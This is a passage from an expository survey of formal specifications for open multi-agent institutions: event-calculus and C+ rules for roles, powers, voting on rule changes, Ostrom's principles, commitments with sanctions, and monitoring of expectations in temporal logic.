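ag3 accepted the quote without permission, because it could not afford the book. It had the power to accept, however, so the contract was binding. It is odd that a consumer could not find 23 when applicants need 1,000. The explanation is that ag3 held the role from the start, and the program checks the balance only when an agent applies. Artikis and Sergot also offer a rule that suspends anyone who stops meeting the conditions of a role. Had it been in force, ag3 could not have made the contract.

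The limit on consumers has a similar gap, because the rule for resigning takes no account of the ratio of consumers to merchants. At time 24 there were two merchants and three consumers, so the authority could still have admitted ag5. If it had, then after ag3 was removed and ag1 resigned there would have been three consumers and one merchant, which is over the limit.

### Changing the rules by vote

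Artikis and Sergot called their specification "static" because the members of this market cannot change the 1,000 threshold or the ratio. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) described a way for agents to change such rules during a run. Artikis had published an event-calculus version in 2009 and wrote this one in C+, the action language used for one version of the contract net.

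The example is a group of *subjects* who share a resource, such as a processor. A chair gives one subject at a time "the floor", meaning exclusive use of the resource. The designer leaves three parts of the rules open to change, which Artikis calls *degrees of freedom*:

- how the chair chooses the next subject, with four options that include first come, first served and random choice;
- how many times in a row the same subject may have the floor (3, 6 or 9);
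- whether the holder may use the resource for anything, or only for the purpose stated in the request.

These options give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete sets of rules, or *specification points*. The agents can only choose among rules that the designer has already written. Each optional rule has an extra condition that makes it apply only at certain specification points, so moving to another point switches some rules off and others on.

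To change the rules, a subject proposes a new specification point. If nobody seconds the proposal, it lapses. If someone seconds it and nobody objects, it takes effect without a vote. An objection leads to a debate and then a vote, after which the chair declares the result. Subjects under sanction cannot vote.

A subject has the power to propose a point only if that point differs from the current one, no vote on that level's rules is in progress, and the new rules have any properties the designer requires. In the example, Artikis excludes the three points that would give priority to subjects with a particular purpose and then let them use the resource for something else.

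The procedure can also apply to itself. Sharing the resource is level 0. Level 1 is a vote on the rules of level 0, and level 2 is a vote on the rules of level 1, such as the majority required. The agents can't change the rules of the highest level.

Artikis also wanted to discourage abrupt changes, so he defined a distance between specification points. The designer gives each option a number, v, and each degree of freedom a weight, w. In the computational experiments the distance between points p and q is a weighted sum of differences:

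```
d(p, q) = w₁·|v(p₁) − v(q₁)| + w₂·|v(p₂) − v(q₂)| + w₃·|v(p₃) − v(q₃)|
```

If the limits of 3, 6 and 9 turns are numbered 1, 2 and 3, with a weight of 1, moving from 3 turns to 9 is a distance of 2. If the maximum distance allowed is 1, the subjects have to adopt the limit of 6 first. The expected utility of the proposed rules must also reach a set threshold or exceed that of the present rules. This utility might be based on how long subjects wait for the floor.

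These two tests determine whether a subject has *permission* to make a proposal. They don't affect its power to make one, so a forbidden proposal can still become a rule, although its proposer incurs a sanction. When the utility of the present rules falls below the threshold, subjects are obliged to propose a change. As written, this rule obliges every subject to propose every permitted alternative, although only one vote can take place at a time.

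The worked example has a chair and six subjects. Four subjects request the floor, in the order sub1, sub2, sub3, sub5. Under first come, first served, sub1 would get it. Both sub3 and sub5 would prefer a random choice, but changing the level 0 rules requires a 75% majority.

They therefore start one level up. At time 14, sub3 proposes that level 1 votes should need only a simple majority. The proposal is permitted and passes at level 2 by five votes to one. At time 35, sub5 proposes random choice. Its expected utility is below both the threshold and the current rule's expected utility, so the proposal is forbidden and sub5 loses its vote. The others approve the change by three votes to two, and at time 58 the chair gives the floor to sub3.

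The proposal received three votes out of five, or 60%, so it would have failed under the old majority. Even with sub5's vote, four out of six would not have been enough. The sanction took one vote away from the proposal's supporters, but they had enough without it. The tests also applied to each proposal separately, so sub3's proposal passed although its purpose was to get a forbidden one adopted. To prevent this, a designer could make the utility test a condition of the power to propose.

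Artikis scripted these events and chose the thresholds arbitrarily, so the run shows how the procedure works but not how often agents would exploit it. He used the Causal Calculator to check some general properties, for instance that no agent is ever both obliged and forbidden to propose the same change.

On a real network, the agents may not all learn of a new rule at once. Artikis and Pitt point out that some may be offline and others in the middle of a transaction under the old rules. They describe the Law-Governed Interaction framework, in which a control device attached to each agent blocks messages from agents that follow a newer version of the rules. Each new version specifies how to treat messages from agents that still follow the previous one.

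### Ostrom's principles as event-calculus rules

Elinor Ostrom had studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that shared a limited resource without exhausting it. She identified eight principles behind the institutions that lasted. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote six of these principles as event-calculus rules in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012).

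| Ostrom's principle | Event-calculus version |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Only members have the power to demand resources; a *gatekeeper* admits and excludes members |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | The *head* allocates resources by a method that can change, such as a queue or a ration |
| 3. Participation in changing the rules | Members vote on the allocation method |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | A *monitor*, who must be a member, reports anyone who takes too much |
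| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs a member the power to demand; a second can lead to exclusion |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | A member can appeal, and the head can lift the sanction |

The seventh principle, that outside authorities do not challenge the institution, holds automatically because the model contains no outside authorities. Pitt and colleagues left the eighth, on institutions within larger institutions, for later work.

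They treat the choice of rule as a fluent. When the head, C, declares W the winner of a vote on issue M in institution I, the following rule puts the result into effect:

```
initiates(declare(C, W, M, I), M(I) = W, T)
    ← holdsAt(pow(C, declare(C, W, M, I)) = true, T)
```

In their example, the head opens a ballot on the allocation method at time 1, two members vote for rationing at times 2 and 3, and the head closes the ballot at time 4 and declares the result at time 5. The fluent's value changes from *queue* to *ration*. The program contained the rules for both methods from the start, each with a condition on this fluent. The fluent keeps its new value by inertia, so the new method stays in force until another vote.

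To test the principles, Pitt and colleagues simulated 120 agents, 100 of whom began as members. The shared pool holds at most 10,000 units. Each member asks for an average of 50 units in 90% of time steps, so the full membership asks for about 4,500 units per step. The refill rate changes every 50 steps and can be low (up to 35% of capacity), moderate (up to 45%) or high (above 45%), so the refill covers full demand only in the high periods. The institution fails if the pool runs out or no members remain.

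Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times. Outsiders can physically take resources, and in these experiments half of them did. In the first series, all members kept the rules. In the second, half of the members could take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members also took the wrong amount by accident.

| Members' behaviour | Principles in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
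| All comply | 1, with frequent checks on outsiders | pool empty after about 140 steps |
| All comply | 1, with few checks, and 2 | pool empty after about 140 steps |
| All comply | 1, with frequent checks, and 2 | a fifth of institutions last more than twice as long |
| All comply | 1, with frequent checks, 2 and 3 | every institution lasts to the end |
| Half may overuse | 1, with frequent checks, 2 and 3 | four fifths fail before step 140; the rest last little more than 300 steps |

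Principles 4 to 6 are meant to deal with members who take too much. Under principle 4 alone, the gatekeeper excludes a member after the first reported offence. Principle 5 replaces this with suspensions of 5, 10 and then 15 steps. After a suspension, the member may decide to comply better, and only persistent offenders are excluded. Under principle 6, the head lifts a sanction on appeal if nobody has reported the member in the previous 30 steps.

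Each monitoring check on a member takes 50 units from the pool, so checking 10% of 100 members takes 500 units per step, as much as ten members ask for. Checking 1% takes only 50 units but misses more offences.

Pitt and colleagues go too far in concluding that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. They chose refill rates that avoided both constant plenty and permanent crisis, and the results may not hold outside that range.

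The test of principle 3 also changed both who decides and how often. With the principle in force, members vote on the allocation method at every step. Without it, an external body decides by the same process, but only every 50 steps. The members' success may therefore come from reacting faster rather than from having a say. A run with the external body deciding at every step would have separated the two explanations.

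The simulation tests Ostrom's ideas more than it tests the event calculus. Pitt and colleagues rewrote the rules as C++ functions, which was possible because the events arrived in order and each could update the current state. They also did not study role assignment. The head, gatekeeper and monitor were always present, and excluded members could never return.

### Rules that agents can inspect

When rules can change, agents need a way to find out which ones are in force. *MANET*, by Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher, uses the Object Event Calculus, in which a fluent is an attribute of an object and events can create and destroy objects. *MANET* represents institutions, and the norms, roles, agreements and sanctions inside them, as objects. An agent can therefore look up a norm before acting, much as it would look up the price of an item.

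In an example from Tampitsikas and colleagues, hospitals trade medical supplies through Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. Agents create a new institution for each auction and join it by adding themselves to an agreement that everyone can see. The abstract describes institutions that agents can modify, but they left changes to the norms of an existing institution for future work.

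Their rules also conflict with their aim of leaving agents free to break norms and face sanctions. The main rule for recording an attempted act requires the agent to have both power and permission, so a forbidden attempt is never recorded as an event. The sanctions in their example are for unmet obligations.

### Leaving a role with a duty outstanding

If a merchant sells a book and tries to leave the market before delivering it, Artikis and Sergot's rules give the resignation no effect until the merchant either delivers the book or misses the deadline and is sanctioned. This protects the buyer from a formal resignation but not from a merchant that goes offline, because removing the merchant's power to resign doesn't remove its physical ability to disconnect.

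The outcome is less clear if the institution takes the role away. Artikis and Sergot state that an agent who loses a role also loses its obligations, whereas a suspended agent keeps them. However, their printed rules do not end a consumer's obligation to pay when the role is lost. The obligation begins with an event and persists by inertia until the consumer pays or the deadline passes, and neither rule for ending it refers to the role. If ag3 had owed money for a second book with a later deadline, that obligation would have continued after ag3 stopped being a consumer. ag3 could still have paid, since payment does not require the role. But if it had not, the printed penalties would have had no effect, because they suspend or remove a role that ag3 no longer had.

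To implement the policy Artikis and Sergot describe, the designer would have to add a rule that ends these obligations when the role ends. Removal from the role would then cancel an agent's debts, so an agent that owes a lot could want to be removed. Keeping the debts and using a fine as the penalty seems safer.

Tampitsikas and colleagues let a buyer leave an auction before paying, but impose a fixed fine of 200 credits. The minimum price in their sample agreement is also 200, so a buyer who kept a more expensive item without paying for it would gain.

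Pitt and colleagues' rules handle the head's duties differently. The head must allocate resources to the member at the front of the queue, and the program derives this obligation from who is currently head and what is currently in the queue. If the head changes, the new head takes on the waiting demands and the old one owes nothing. This suits the duties of an office but would work poorly for debts, since a new merchant would owe a book to the previous merchant's customer. It also lets a negligent head escape responsibility by resigning, unless another rule has already recorded the breach.

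The monitor's duty to report on the state of the pool does not automatically pass to a new monitor, because it depends on when the monitor holding the role last reported. A new monitor has not yet reported, so the condition fails and no obligation arises unless the designer supplies a starting value.

The same difference matters when the rules change but the holder of the role stays. If members vote to replace the queue with a ration of 30, someone who has already asked for 50 is now due only 30, because the program derives the head's duty from the method currently in force. A NetBill contract, once made, would survive a change in the rules about making contracts. Artikis and Pitt describe two legal operations that a designer can choose between. *Annulment* removes a norm and all its past effects, while *abrogation* removes the norm but keeps its past effects.

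## Norms addressed to roles and turned into commitments, 2008 to 2009

In the NetBill market and the shared pool, the designer's rule for each duty determined what happened to it when its holder left the role. In 2008, Fornara and Colombetti proposed representing the norm and the duty as separate fluents. An agent comes under the norm by taking a role. The duty is a *commitment* that one named agent, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. It begins only when an event activates the norm.

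Fornara and Colombetti named their model OCeAN, for Ontology, CommitmEnts, Authorizations and Norms, and wrote it in Mueller's discrete event calculus. Its general part defines commitments, powers, roles and norms for any institution, and the designer adds the rules of a particular one, such as an auction. They criticized Artikis and colleagues for defining similar concepts only for the contract net. An agent that can interpret OCeAN's general part could in principle move from one auction house to another without reprogramming.

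### The life of a commitment

A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a content and a state. The content is a statement about an interval of time, for example that Bob opens an auction between time 4 and time 5. Its truth value starts as undefined. If the debtor must do something, the value becomes true when the debtor does it within the interval, and false if the interval ends first. If the debtor must refrain from something, the value becomes false as soon as the debtor does it, and becomes true only if the interval ends without a breach.

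As in the contract net, the passing of a deadline is an event: OCeAN has an event elapse(t) that happens at every time t. In the notation used for the committee, with P for the statement that Fact comes to hold between Start and End, the rules for a required action are:

```
initiates(E, value(P, true), T)
    ← holdsAt(value(P, undefined), T) ∧ initiates(E, Fact, T)
      ∧ Start − 1 ≤ T ∧ T < End

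initiates(elapse(End), value(P, false), T)
    ← holdsAt(value(P, undefined), T)
```

The first rule starts counting one step early because the effect of an event appears one step after it. The state of the commitment then follows the value of its content. These rules leave out some special cases, with D for the debtor and C for the creditor:

```
initiates(create(D, C, P), comm(pending, D, C, P), T)
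    ← holdsAt(value(P, undefined), T)

initiates(E, comm(fulfilled, D, C, P), T)
    ← holdsAt(comm(pending, D, C, P), T)
      ∧ initiates(E, value(P, true), T)

initiates(E, comm(violated, D, C, P), T)
    ← holdsAt(comm(pending, D, C, P), T)
      ∧ initiates(E, value(P, false), T)

initiates(cancel(D, C, P), comm(cancelled, D, C, P), T)
    ← holdsAt(comm(pending, D, C, P), T)

terminates(E, comm(pending, D, C, P), T)
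    ← holdsAt(comm(pending, D, C, P), T)
      ∧ initiates(E, comm(New, D, C, P), T) ∧ New ≠ pending
```

Several of these rules have *initiates* among their conditions, so that one effect of an event brings about another. The standard method for compiling event-calculus rules can't handle such rules, so Fornara and Colombetti had to replace each one with a separate rule for every event that could trigger it. The general part of OCeAN therefore needs some rewriting for each institution before a program can run it.

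Commitments can also come from messages. In one of their runs, a seller promises at time 1 to deliver a CD by time 5, on condition that the buyer agrees by time 3 to pay for it. The seller's commitment is conditional at first and becomes pending at time 3, because the buyer agrees at time 2. The seller delivers at time 4, so from time 5 the seller's commitment is fulfilled and the buyer's commitment to pay, which was conditional on delivery, is pending. The buyer pays at time 6. If the buyer had never agreed, the seller's commitment would have been cancelled and the seller would have done nothing wrong.

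Fornara and Colombetti see this as a main advantage of their approach, because an agent that can reason about commitments can deal with both promises and norms.

### What a norm contains

| Field | Meaning | Value in the auction example |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | the agent who has to comply | the auctioneer |
| Creditor | the agent to whom the debtor owes compliance | the auction house |
| Content | the required or forbidden action, with its time limits | open the auction between times 4 and 5 |
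| Condition | something else that has to be true for the duty to bind | none |
| Activating event | the event that creates the commitment | time 3 elapses |
| Active sanction | what a violator has to do | pay the auction house 1 between times 6 and 7 |
| Passive sanction | a power that someone else gains after a violation | the auction house may lower its trust in the auctioneer |

OCeAN needs no field for permission, because it permits whatever it does not forbid. The contract net had the opposite default. Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti (2006) call that default "rather unnatural" in *Agent communication and artificial institutions*, because the designer has to list every action that agents may perform.

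### From the role to its holder

OCeAN fills in the auctioneer's name when the system appoints someone:

```
initiates(assign(System, A, auctioneer, Auction),
          norm(Id, A, auction_house, P, Trigger, Fine, Power), T)

happensAt(create(D, C, P), T)
    ← holdsAt(norm(Id, D, C, P, Trigger, Fine, Power), T)
      ∧ happensAt(Trigger, T)
```

When the system makes Bob auctioneer at time 1, the first rule produces a norm with Bob as debtor, which holds from time 2. He has no duty yet. When the activating event happens at time 3, the second rule creates a commitment with the same debtor, creditor and content as the norm, and this commitment is pending from time 4.

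A norm that connects two roles needs more rules. In Fornara and Colombetti's example, a boss must pay each employee at the end of the month. One rule covers a boss who takes office before the employee, and another covers the reverse order. A boss with three employees is subject to three norms, each with a different creditor.

In a companion paper, *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti keep the norm addressed to a role until the activating event happens. A rule then creates a commitment for each agent who holds the role at that moment. If employees have to report to their director on the last day of the month, each employee gets a commitment on that day, with their own director as creditor. The time limits count from the activating event, so the same norm can apply every month.

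The timing is less carefully specified in the event-calculus version. Its printed salary norm activates at time 31 but counts the days for payment from when the system appoints the employee. Someone who joined at time 5 would be due a salary by time 7, before the norm became active.

### Fines and powers to punish

Fornara and Colombetti distinguish two kinds of sanction by who has to act. An *active sanction* is something the violator has to do, such as paying a fine or compensating a victim. A *passive sanction* gives someone else a power that they did not have before the violation:

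```
happensAt(create(D, C, Fine), T)
    ← holdsAt(norm(Id, D, C, P, Trigger, Fine, Power), T)
      ∧ happensAt(E, T) ∧ initiates(E, comm(violated, D, C, P), T)

initiates(E, Power, T)
    ← holdsAt(norm(Id, D, C, P, Trigger, Fine, Power), T)
      ∧ initiates(E, comm(violated, D, C, P), T)
```

Under the salary norm, a boss who misses payday must pay 10% extra within a few days, and another agent gains the power to reduce the boss's reputation by two points.

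That agent may decide not to use the power. If punishment is essential, the designer can add a second norm that obliges the enforcer to act. For example, when a conference referee misses a review deadline, the organisers have to give the paper to someone else. But the organisers could break that norm too, so the designer has to leave some violation unpunished or keep adding norms forever. The companion paper avoids this problem by giving the power to the system itself, which always follows its rules. In its Dutch auction, the auctioneer has to lower the price when nobody has bid for a certain time. If the auctioneer fails to, the system may announce the lower price itself, which both penalises the auctioneer and keeps the auction going.

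The two papers record the payment of a fine differently. In the event-calculus version, the fine is a new commitment, and the original one remains violated permanently, even after the debtor pays. The companion paper rejects this because the program must then track which payment makes up for which violation. It makes sanctions part of the commitment itself, so a violated commitment becomes *extinguished* if the debtor makes amends in time and *irrecoverable* if not.

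### One auctioneer on time and one late

Fornara and Colombetti's published run has a single auctioneer, Bob, who opens the auction on time. The table below adds a second auction with the same timetable, whose auctioneer, Dana, misses the deadline. The printed norm names Bob as the one who pays the fine, so Dana would owe the auction house a payment by Bob. The norm is changed here so that each auctioneer pays their own fine.

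| Time | Event at that time | Bob's situation at that time | Dana's situation at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the system appoints both auctioneers and two participants for each auction | no role | no role |
| 2 | | under the norm, with the power to open | under the norm, with the power to open |
| 3 | time 3 elapses and activates both norms | as at time 2 | as at time 2 |
| 4 | Bob opens his auction | commitment pending | commitment pending |
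| 5 | time 5 elapses | commitment fulfilled | commitment pending |
| 6 | Dana pays the fine | commitment fulfilled | commitment violated; fine pending; the house may lower its trust |
| 7 | | commitment fulfilled | commitment violated; fine paid; the house may still lower its trust |

Once time 5 elapses, the content of Dana's commitment is false. The same event makes the commitment violated, creates the fine and gives the auction house its power, all from time 6. Opening the auction at time 5 would have been too late, because it would have counted as open only from time 6. If Dana doesn't pay the fine at time 6, it becomes violated from time 8, and nothing more happens because OCeAN has no sanctions for violating a sanction.

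After Dana has paid, the auction house still has its power and could use it repeatedly. The companion paper calls for a rule that removes such a power once someone has used it. In the event-calculus version, Fornara and Colombetti leave the difference between single-use and repeatable powers for future work.

Under a general rule, nobody can open an auction until its starting time has elapsed. If the starting time is 4, the elapse event at time 4 makes opening possible only from time 5, which is too late to meet the deadline, so every auctioneer would incur the fine. The published run avoids this by assuming that opening is possible from the outset.

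Another gap depends on the order of appointments. The auctioneer gets the power to open the auction only if it has two participants by the time of the appointment, but the norm applies regardless. If the system appointed Dana first and the participants later, Dana would have a duty to open the auction but no power to do it. *Artificial Institutions* (Fornara, Viganò and colleagues, 2008) gives an earlier version of the norm, which creates the duty only if at least two participants have registered.

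Suppose instead that the system dismisses Dana at time 4. Fornara and Colombetti say the designer should write a rule that ends the norm when an agent leaves the role. The commitment is a separate fluent, so it persists and becomes violated as before. But both sanction rules require the norm to hold when the deadline passes, and the norm has ended by time 5, so Dana owes no fine. This is fair to an auctioneer who could no longer open the auction, but less fair to employees whose boss leaves just before the pay deadline, because they lose the 10% surcharge. In the companion paper's version, the surcharge would still apply because the sanctions are part of the commitment.

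### Debtors, creditors and duties owed to nobody in particular

Every commitment names a creditor, and only that creditor can cancel it while it is pending. If the commitment came from a norm, cancelling it exempts the debtor from that norm on that occasion. Dana's fine is also a pending commitment, so the auction house, as its creditor, could waive it.

Naming the parties also helps when two agreements conflict. In the companion paper, an auction house promises a seller not to sell below a minimum price, but the auctioneer has the power to sell for less and does so. The sale is valid, so the buyer keeps the goods. The auction house has violated its commitment to the seller and has to pay them the difference within 15 days.

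Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012) note in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* that an agent traditionally becomes a debtor only through its own acts. Bob's commitment, however, follows from an appointment by the system, and no rule makes it depend on his acceptance. In OCeAN, a request creates only a *precommitment*, which the other agent can refuse, and a designer could handle appointments in the same way. Naming the debtor can also be too strict. In Chesani and colleagues' example, a customer who rents a car owes the fee, but anyone may pay it on the customer's behalf. In OCeAN, a friend's payment would not settle Dana's fine, because the commitment's content specifies that Dana pays.

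The creditor is often harder to identify. When Dana's auction starts late, the participants have to wait, but Dana owes them nothing and they have no claim to the fine. A rule against noise in a library protects whoever is reading there. Even the published auction run is inconsistent, since the creditor is the system in the event that creates Bob's commitment but the auction house in the resulting commitment.

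In the 2006 version, Fornara and colleagues gave norms no creditor. Commitments that came from norms bound the agent to the system, which counted as an agent for this purpose. This distinguished them from commitments that agents had made to each other. In the companion paper's more developed account, Fornara and Colombetti say that an "institutionalized agent", such as a university, a hospital or a company, can be the creditor of its own bylaws. A real hospital can act only through a human representative, but in software a program can act as the hospital. Fornara and Colombetti treat the position as a role that exactly one agent holds.

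This gives every norm a creditor, but it also lets the institution waive rules that exist to protect other people. For example, a hospital could exempt a surgeon from handwashing, and the patients could not prevent it. A designer could deny the creditors of such norms the power to cancel, but OCeAN as written gives that power to every creditor. The 2006 version also allows a group to be the creditor. Fornara and colleagues observe that a commitment to a group need not be the same as a separate commitment to each member, but they do not pursue the question. For the library rule, it may be simpler to drop the creditor and use an expectation, which is a broader category than a commitment.

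## Expectations about the future and how their violation is detected, 2005 to 2014

An *expectation* is a condition on the future that an agent has an interest in monitoring. Sengupta and colleagues take this idea from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In their example, a ringmaster expects his acrobats to form a tower, and he has to know whether they do because he is responsible for entertaining the audience. A library's rule against noise can also serve as an expectation, because the librarian wants to know when somebody breaks it, even though the rule has no obvious creditor.

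Stephen Cranefield, a computer scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, chose to formalise expectations in general because they can come from many sources. A shopkeeper may expect a van on Friday because the supplier promised or announced it, a contract requires it, or vans have always come on Fridays. Checking whether the van arrived is the same task in every case. *Verifying Social Expectations by Model Checking Truncated Paths* (Cranefield and Winikoff, 2007) argues that all these expectations have the same basic meaning, but differ in how they arise, in what should follow a fulfilment or a violation, and in the information attached to them, such as the debtor and creditor of a commitment. Some expectations don't concern agents at all, such as the expectation that the sun will rise each morning, an example given in *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield,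 Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011).

The logic detects the same violation whatever the source of the expectation, so the designer has to record the source and write a suitable response. If the van doesn't come, a shopkeeper with a contract has a complaint against the supplier, while one who relied on habit has only learned that the habit was unreliable. Later researchers have begun to separate empirical expectations, about what other people will do, from normative ones, about what they think others ought to do, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025).

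### A market report every week for a year

The work began with Cranefield's *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems* (2005). In an open system, nobody can inspect the agents' code to make sure they will follow the rules, so Cranefield wanted a program that checks their conduct while the system runs. Each rule in the language has a condition about the past and present, and an expectation about the future that arises whenever the condition is true.

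In Cranefield's example, a company sells market reports. A customer who pays within a week of receiving an offer can expect a report every week for 52 weeks, or until the customer cancels. Cranefield expresses this in one rule. Fornara and Colombetti's model would require 52 commitments and some way of cancelling those that remain, because the content of each commitment is one statement about one interval.

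The checking program runs whenever an agent acts or observes an event that it considers significant. It takes the expectations left over from the previous state and adds a new one for each rule whose condition is now true. Then it evaluates every expectation as far as the record allows. It reports a fulfilment if the result is true and a violation if it is false. If the result is not yet known, it keeps the unevaluated part for the next state.

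The language measures time in units such as hours and weeks, but two agents don't observe a payment at the same instant, and their clocks may differ. Cranefield therefore uses the sending time that the sender puts on each message. This works if the deadlines are much longer than the likely delays, but another mechanism must deal with forged times. Also, because the program runs only when something happens, it would not detect that a deadline had passed until the next event. The *elapse* events in Fornara and Colombetti's model and the whole-number time steps of the discrete event calculus prevent this. Cranefield's prototype used whole numbers for times and a fixed database of states, and was not connected to any agent.

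### Next, eventually, always and never

Cranefield carried expectations forward by adapting *progression*, a technique from Bacchus and Kabanza's planning program TLPlan. Progression evaluates as much of a formula as the present state allows and restates the rest for the next time point.

The formulas are in linear temporal logic, which adds temporal operators to "and", "or" and "not". In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and φ′ is what remains of φ after progression.

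| Formula | Meaning | What remains for the next time point |
|---|---|---|
| p (a simple fact) | p holds now | true if p holds now, otherwise false |
| not φ | φ is not true | not φ′ |
| φ and ψ | both are true | φ′ and ψ′ |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | φ′ or ψ′ |
| next φ | φ is true at the next time point | φ |
| eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later time | φ′ or eventually φ |
| always φ | φ is true now and at all later times | φ′ and always φ |
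| never φ | φ is not true now or at any later time | (not φ′) and never φ |
| φ until ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true until then | ψ′ or (φ′ and (φ until ψ)) |

Cranefield and Winikoff give rules for "not", "and", "next" and "until", and the other operators are defined from these. For instance, "eventually φ" means "true until φ". After each step the program simplifies the result, replacing "false or φ" with φ and "true or φ" with true.

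Suppose a seller delivers some goods at time 5 and the buyer has to pay within three time points, counting the delivery as the first. The buyer can then pay at time 5, 6 or 7:

```
pay or next(pay or next(pay))
```

If the buyer doesn't pay at time 5, the first "pay" becomes false. The rule for *next* removes the outer *next* from the rest of the formula, so "pay or next(pay)" remains for time 6. The table shows what the buyer still has to do at each time, and the outcome after the program processes that time's events.

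| Time | If the buyer pays at time 6 | If the buyer never pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | pay or next(pay or next(pay)) | pay or next(pay or next(pay)) |
| 6 | pay or next(pay): fulfilled | pay or next(pay) |
| 7 | nothing remains | pay: violated |

A payment at time 6 makes the first "pay" true, which makes the whole formula true. Without one, only "pay" remains at time 7. If there is still no payment at time 7, "pay" is false, and because no *next* is left to postpone it, the program records a violation. If the buyer had three time points after the delivery, the whole formula would go inside another *next*, and the program would record the violation at time 8.

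A 30-step deadline written this way would need 29 nested *next* operators. Cranefield and colleagues show another way to write a deadline, by treating its arrival as a fact:

```
(not deadline) until (pay and not deadline)
```

This formula stays the same at every step before the deadline unless the buyer pays. If the deadline arrives without a payment, both parts of the progressed formula are false, which is a violation. A payment at the moment of the deadline is too late. A designer who wants to accept such a payment can leave out the second "not deadline".

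If the buyer only has to pay *eventually*, no finite run can contain a violation. At each step without a payment, "eventually pay" progresses to "false or eventually pay", which simplifies to "eventually pay". After a thousand steps the expectation is still pending, because the buyer could pay at step 1,001.

*Always* has the opposite problem. As long as the library is quiet, "always quiet" progresses to "true and always quiet", which simplifies to "always quiet" again. A single noise makes the formula false, but it never becomes true, however long the silence lasts. *Never* works in the same way. A simulation that counted only fulfilments would therefore give the same score, zero, to an agent that kept a prohibition for a thousand steps and to one that broke it at once. To get a definite result in both cases, the designer has to give the expectation an end, such as the close of the round.

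### Judging without hindsight

A complete record makes it easy to judge an expectation too early. Suppose an analyst asks for a report at time 1, expects to receive it eventually, and receives it at time 3. Given the whole record, "eventually report" is already true at time 1. A program that used this fact would declare the expectation fulfilled two steps before the report arrived.

Cranefield and Winikoff prevent this by hiding all states after time t when they evaluate an expectation at t. The expectation is fulfilled at t if the states up to t are enough to prove it true, and violated if they are enough to prove its negation. Otherwise it progresses to t + 1.

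Cranefield and Winikoff use a *strong* and a *weak* reading to handle formulas about missing states. No such formula is true under the strong reading, and every such formula is true under the weak reading. To prove "not φ" under the strong reading, the program must show that φ is false under the weak one. At the last visible state, "next pay" is false under the strong reading but true under the weak one, so the program can prove neither "next pay" nor its negation and leaves the expectation pending.

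Their worked example is a shop's rule that a customer who has placed an order should not place another until paying for the first. In the notation above, each order creates this expectation:

```
next((not order) until pay)
```

In the first run, the customer orders at time 1, pays at time 3 and orders again at time 4. The payment fulfils the expectation from the first order. The second run adds an order at time 2, which violates the first order's expectation and creates a new one that the payment at time 3 fulfils. In both runs, the expectation from the order at time 4 is still pending when the record ends. The program distinguishes these expectations by storing the time at which each one began.

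Keeping that time means that one act can violate many expectations when the condition of a rule lasts. Under Cranefield and Winikoff's definition, a rule creates a new expectation at every time point where its condition is true. Suppose the condition is club membership, and the expectation is that the member never steals. A person who has been a member for ten time points and steals at the tenth violates ten expectations with one theft. If the rule applied only at the moment of joining, the theft would violate one expectation, but that violation would also end it, so a second theft would violate nothing. A designer could avoid both results by creating, at the start of each round, one expectation that lasts until the round ends. Cranefield and Winikoff assume that an expectation can be fulfilled or violated only once, though they mention that an agent may want to hear about repeated violations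 of an *always*.

They implemented the method by extending the Hybrid Logic Model Checker, a program that takes a record and a formula and finds every state in which the formula is true. The implementation worked only on complete records. *Monitoring Social Expectations in Second Life*, by Cranefield and Li, uses a model checker to monitor avatars in an online virtual world. A script detects what the avatars do, sends it to the checker together with the rules, and shows the user any fulfilment or violation. The script limits the monitoring, because Second Life's scripting language cannot detect every event that might matter.

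### Expectations that depend on other expectations

If a borrower fails to return a library book on time, the library should impose a fine. The 2007 logic could not express this rule directly, because a rule's condition could not refer to the violation of another rule.

Cranefield and colleagues found in 2011 that this restriction was unnecessary. Whether an expectation exists, is fulfilled or is violated at a given moment depends only on the states up to that moment. A rule can therefore use this as a condition, like any other fact about the present or past. Such a condition can also appear inside another expectation, because it progresses immediately to true or false.

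Their examples go well beyond fines. A newcomer may have limited access to resources until it passes a test that ends its probation. An agent may wait to take on a duty until it has the means to carry it out, or put off paying a bill until the day it is due. Another may be willing to break a rule only when the boss is out of the office.

Cranefield and colleagues tested one policy on a record with four time points, 0 to 3. The policy states that once p holds, the agent is expected to bring about q eventually. In the record, p holds at time 1 and q at time 3, and the checker correctly finds a fulfilment at time 3 only. They then added a stricter policy, that the agent should fulfil this expectation from time 1 onward but before time 3. The checker finds no fulfilment of the stricter policy at any time, although the original expectation was fulfilled.

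Earlier event-calculus rules could also respond to broken duties. In the contract net, an explorer incurs a sanction if its obligation to report still holds when the report is due. But the designer had to work out what counts as a failure and write the test by hand. Cranefield and colleagues point out that the violation fluent in Artikis and Sergot's work likewise has no built-in meaning, and that the designer's rules determine when it holds. In the logic of expectations, the test for a violation follows from the formula, however complicated the formula is.

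The 2011 program only monitors conduct. An agent that wanted to pay its bills on the last possible day would still need a way to plan for it. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that the agent could add each possible action to the record in turn and run the checker on each result.

### The expectation event calculus

The model checker needs a list of the facts that hold in each state. The event calculus can produce that list from a narrative and a set of effect rules, but it has no construct for expectations. Cranefield (2013), in *Agents and Expectations*, proposed combining the two in the *expectation event calculus*, which extends the discrete event calculus.

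It adds two special kinds of fluent. An *expectation rule*, exp_rule(Cond, Exp), creates the expectation Exp whenever the condition Cond is true. The expectation itself is a fluent of the form exp(Exp). With happ(E) for "event E happens now", the payment rule is:

```
initially(exp_rule(happ(deliver),
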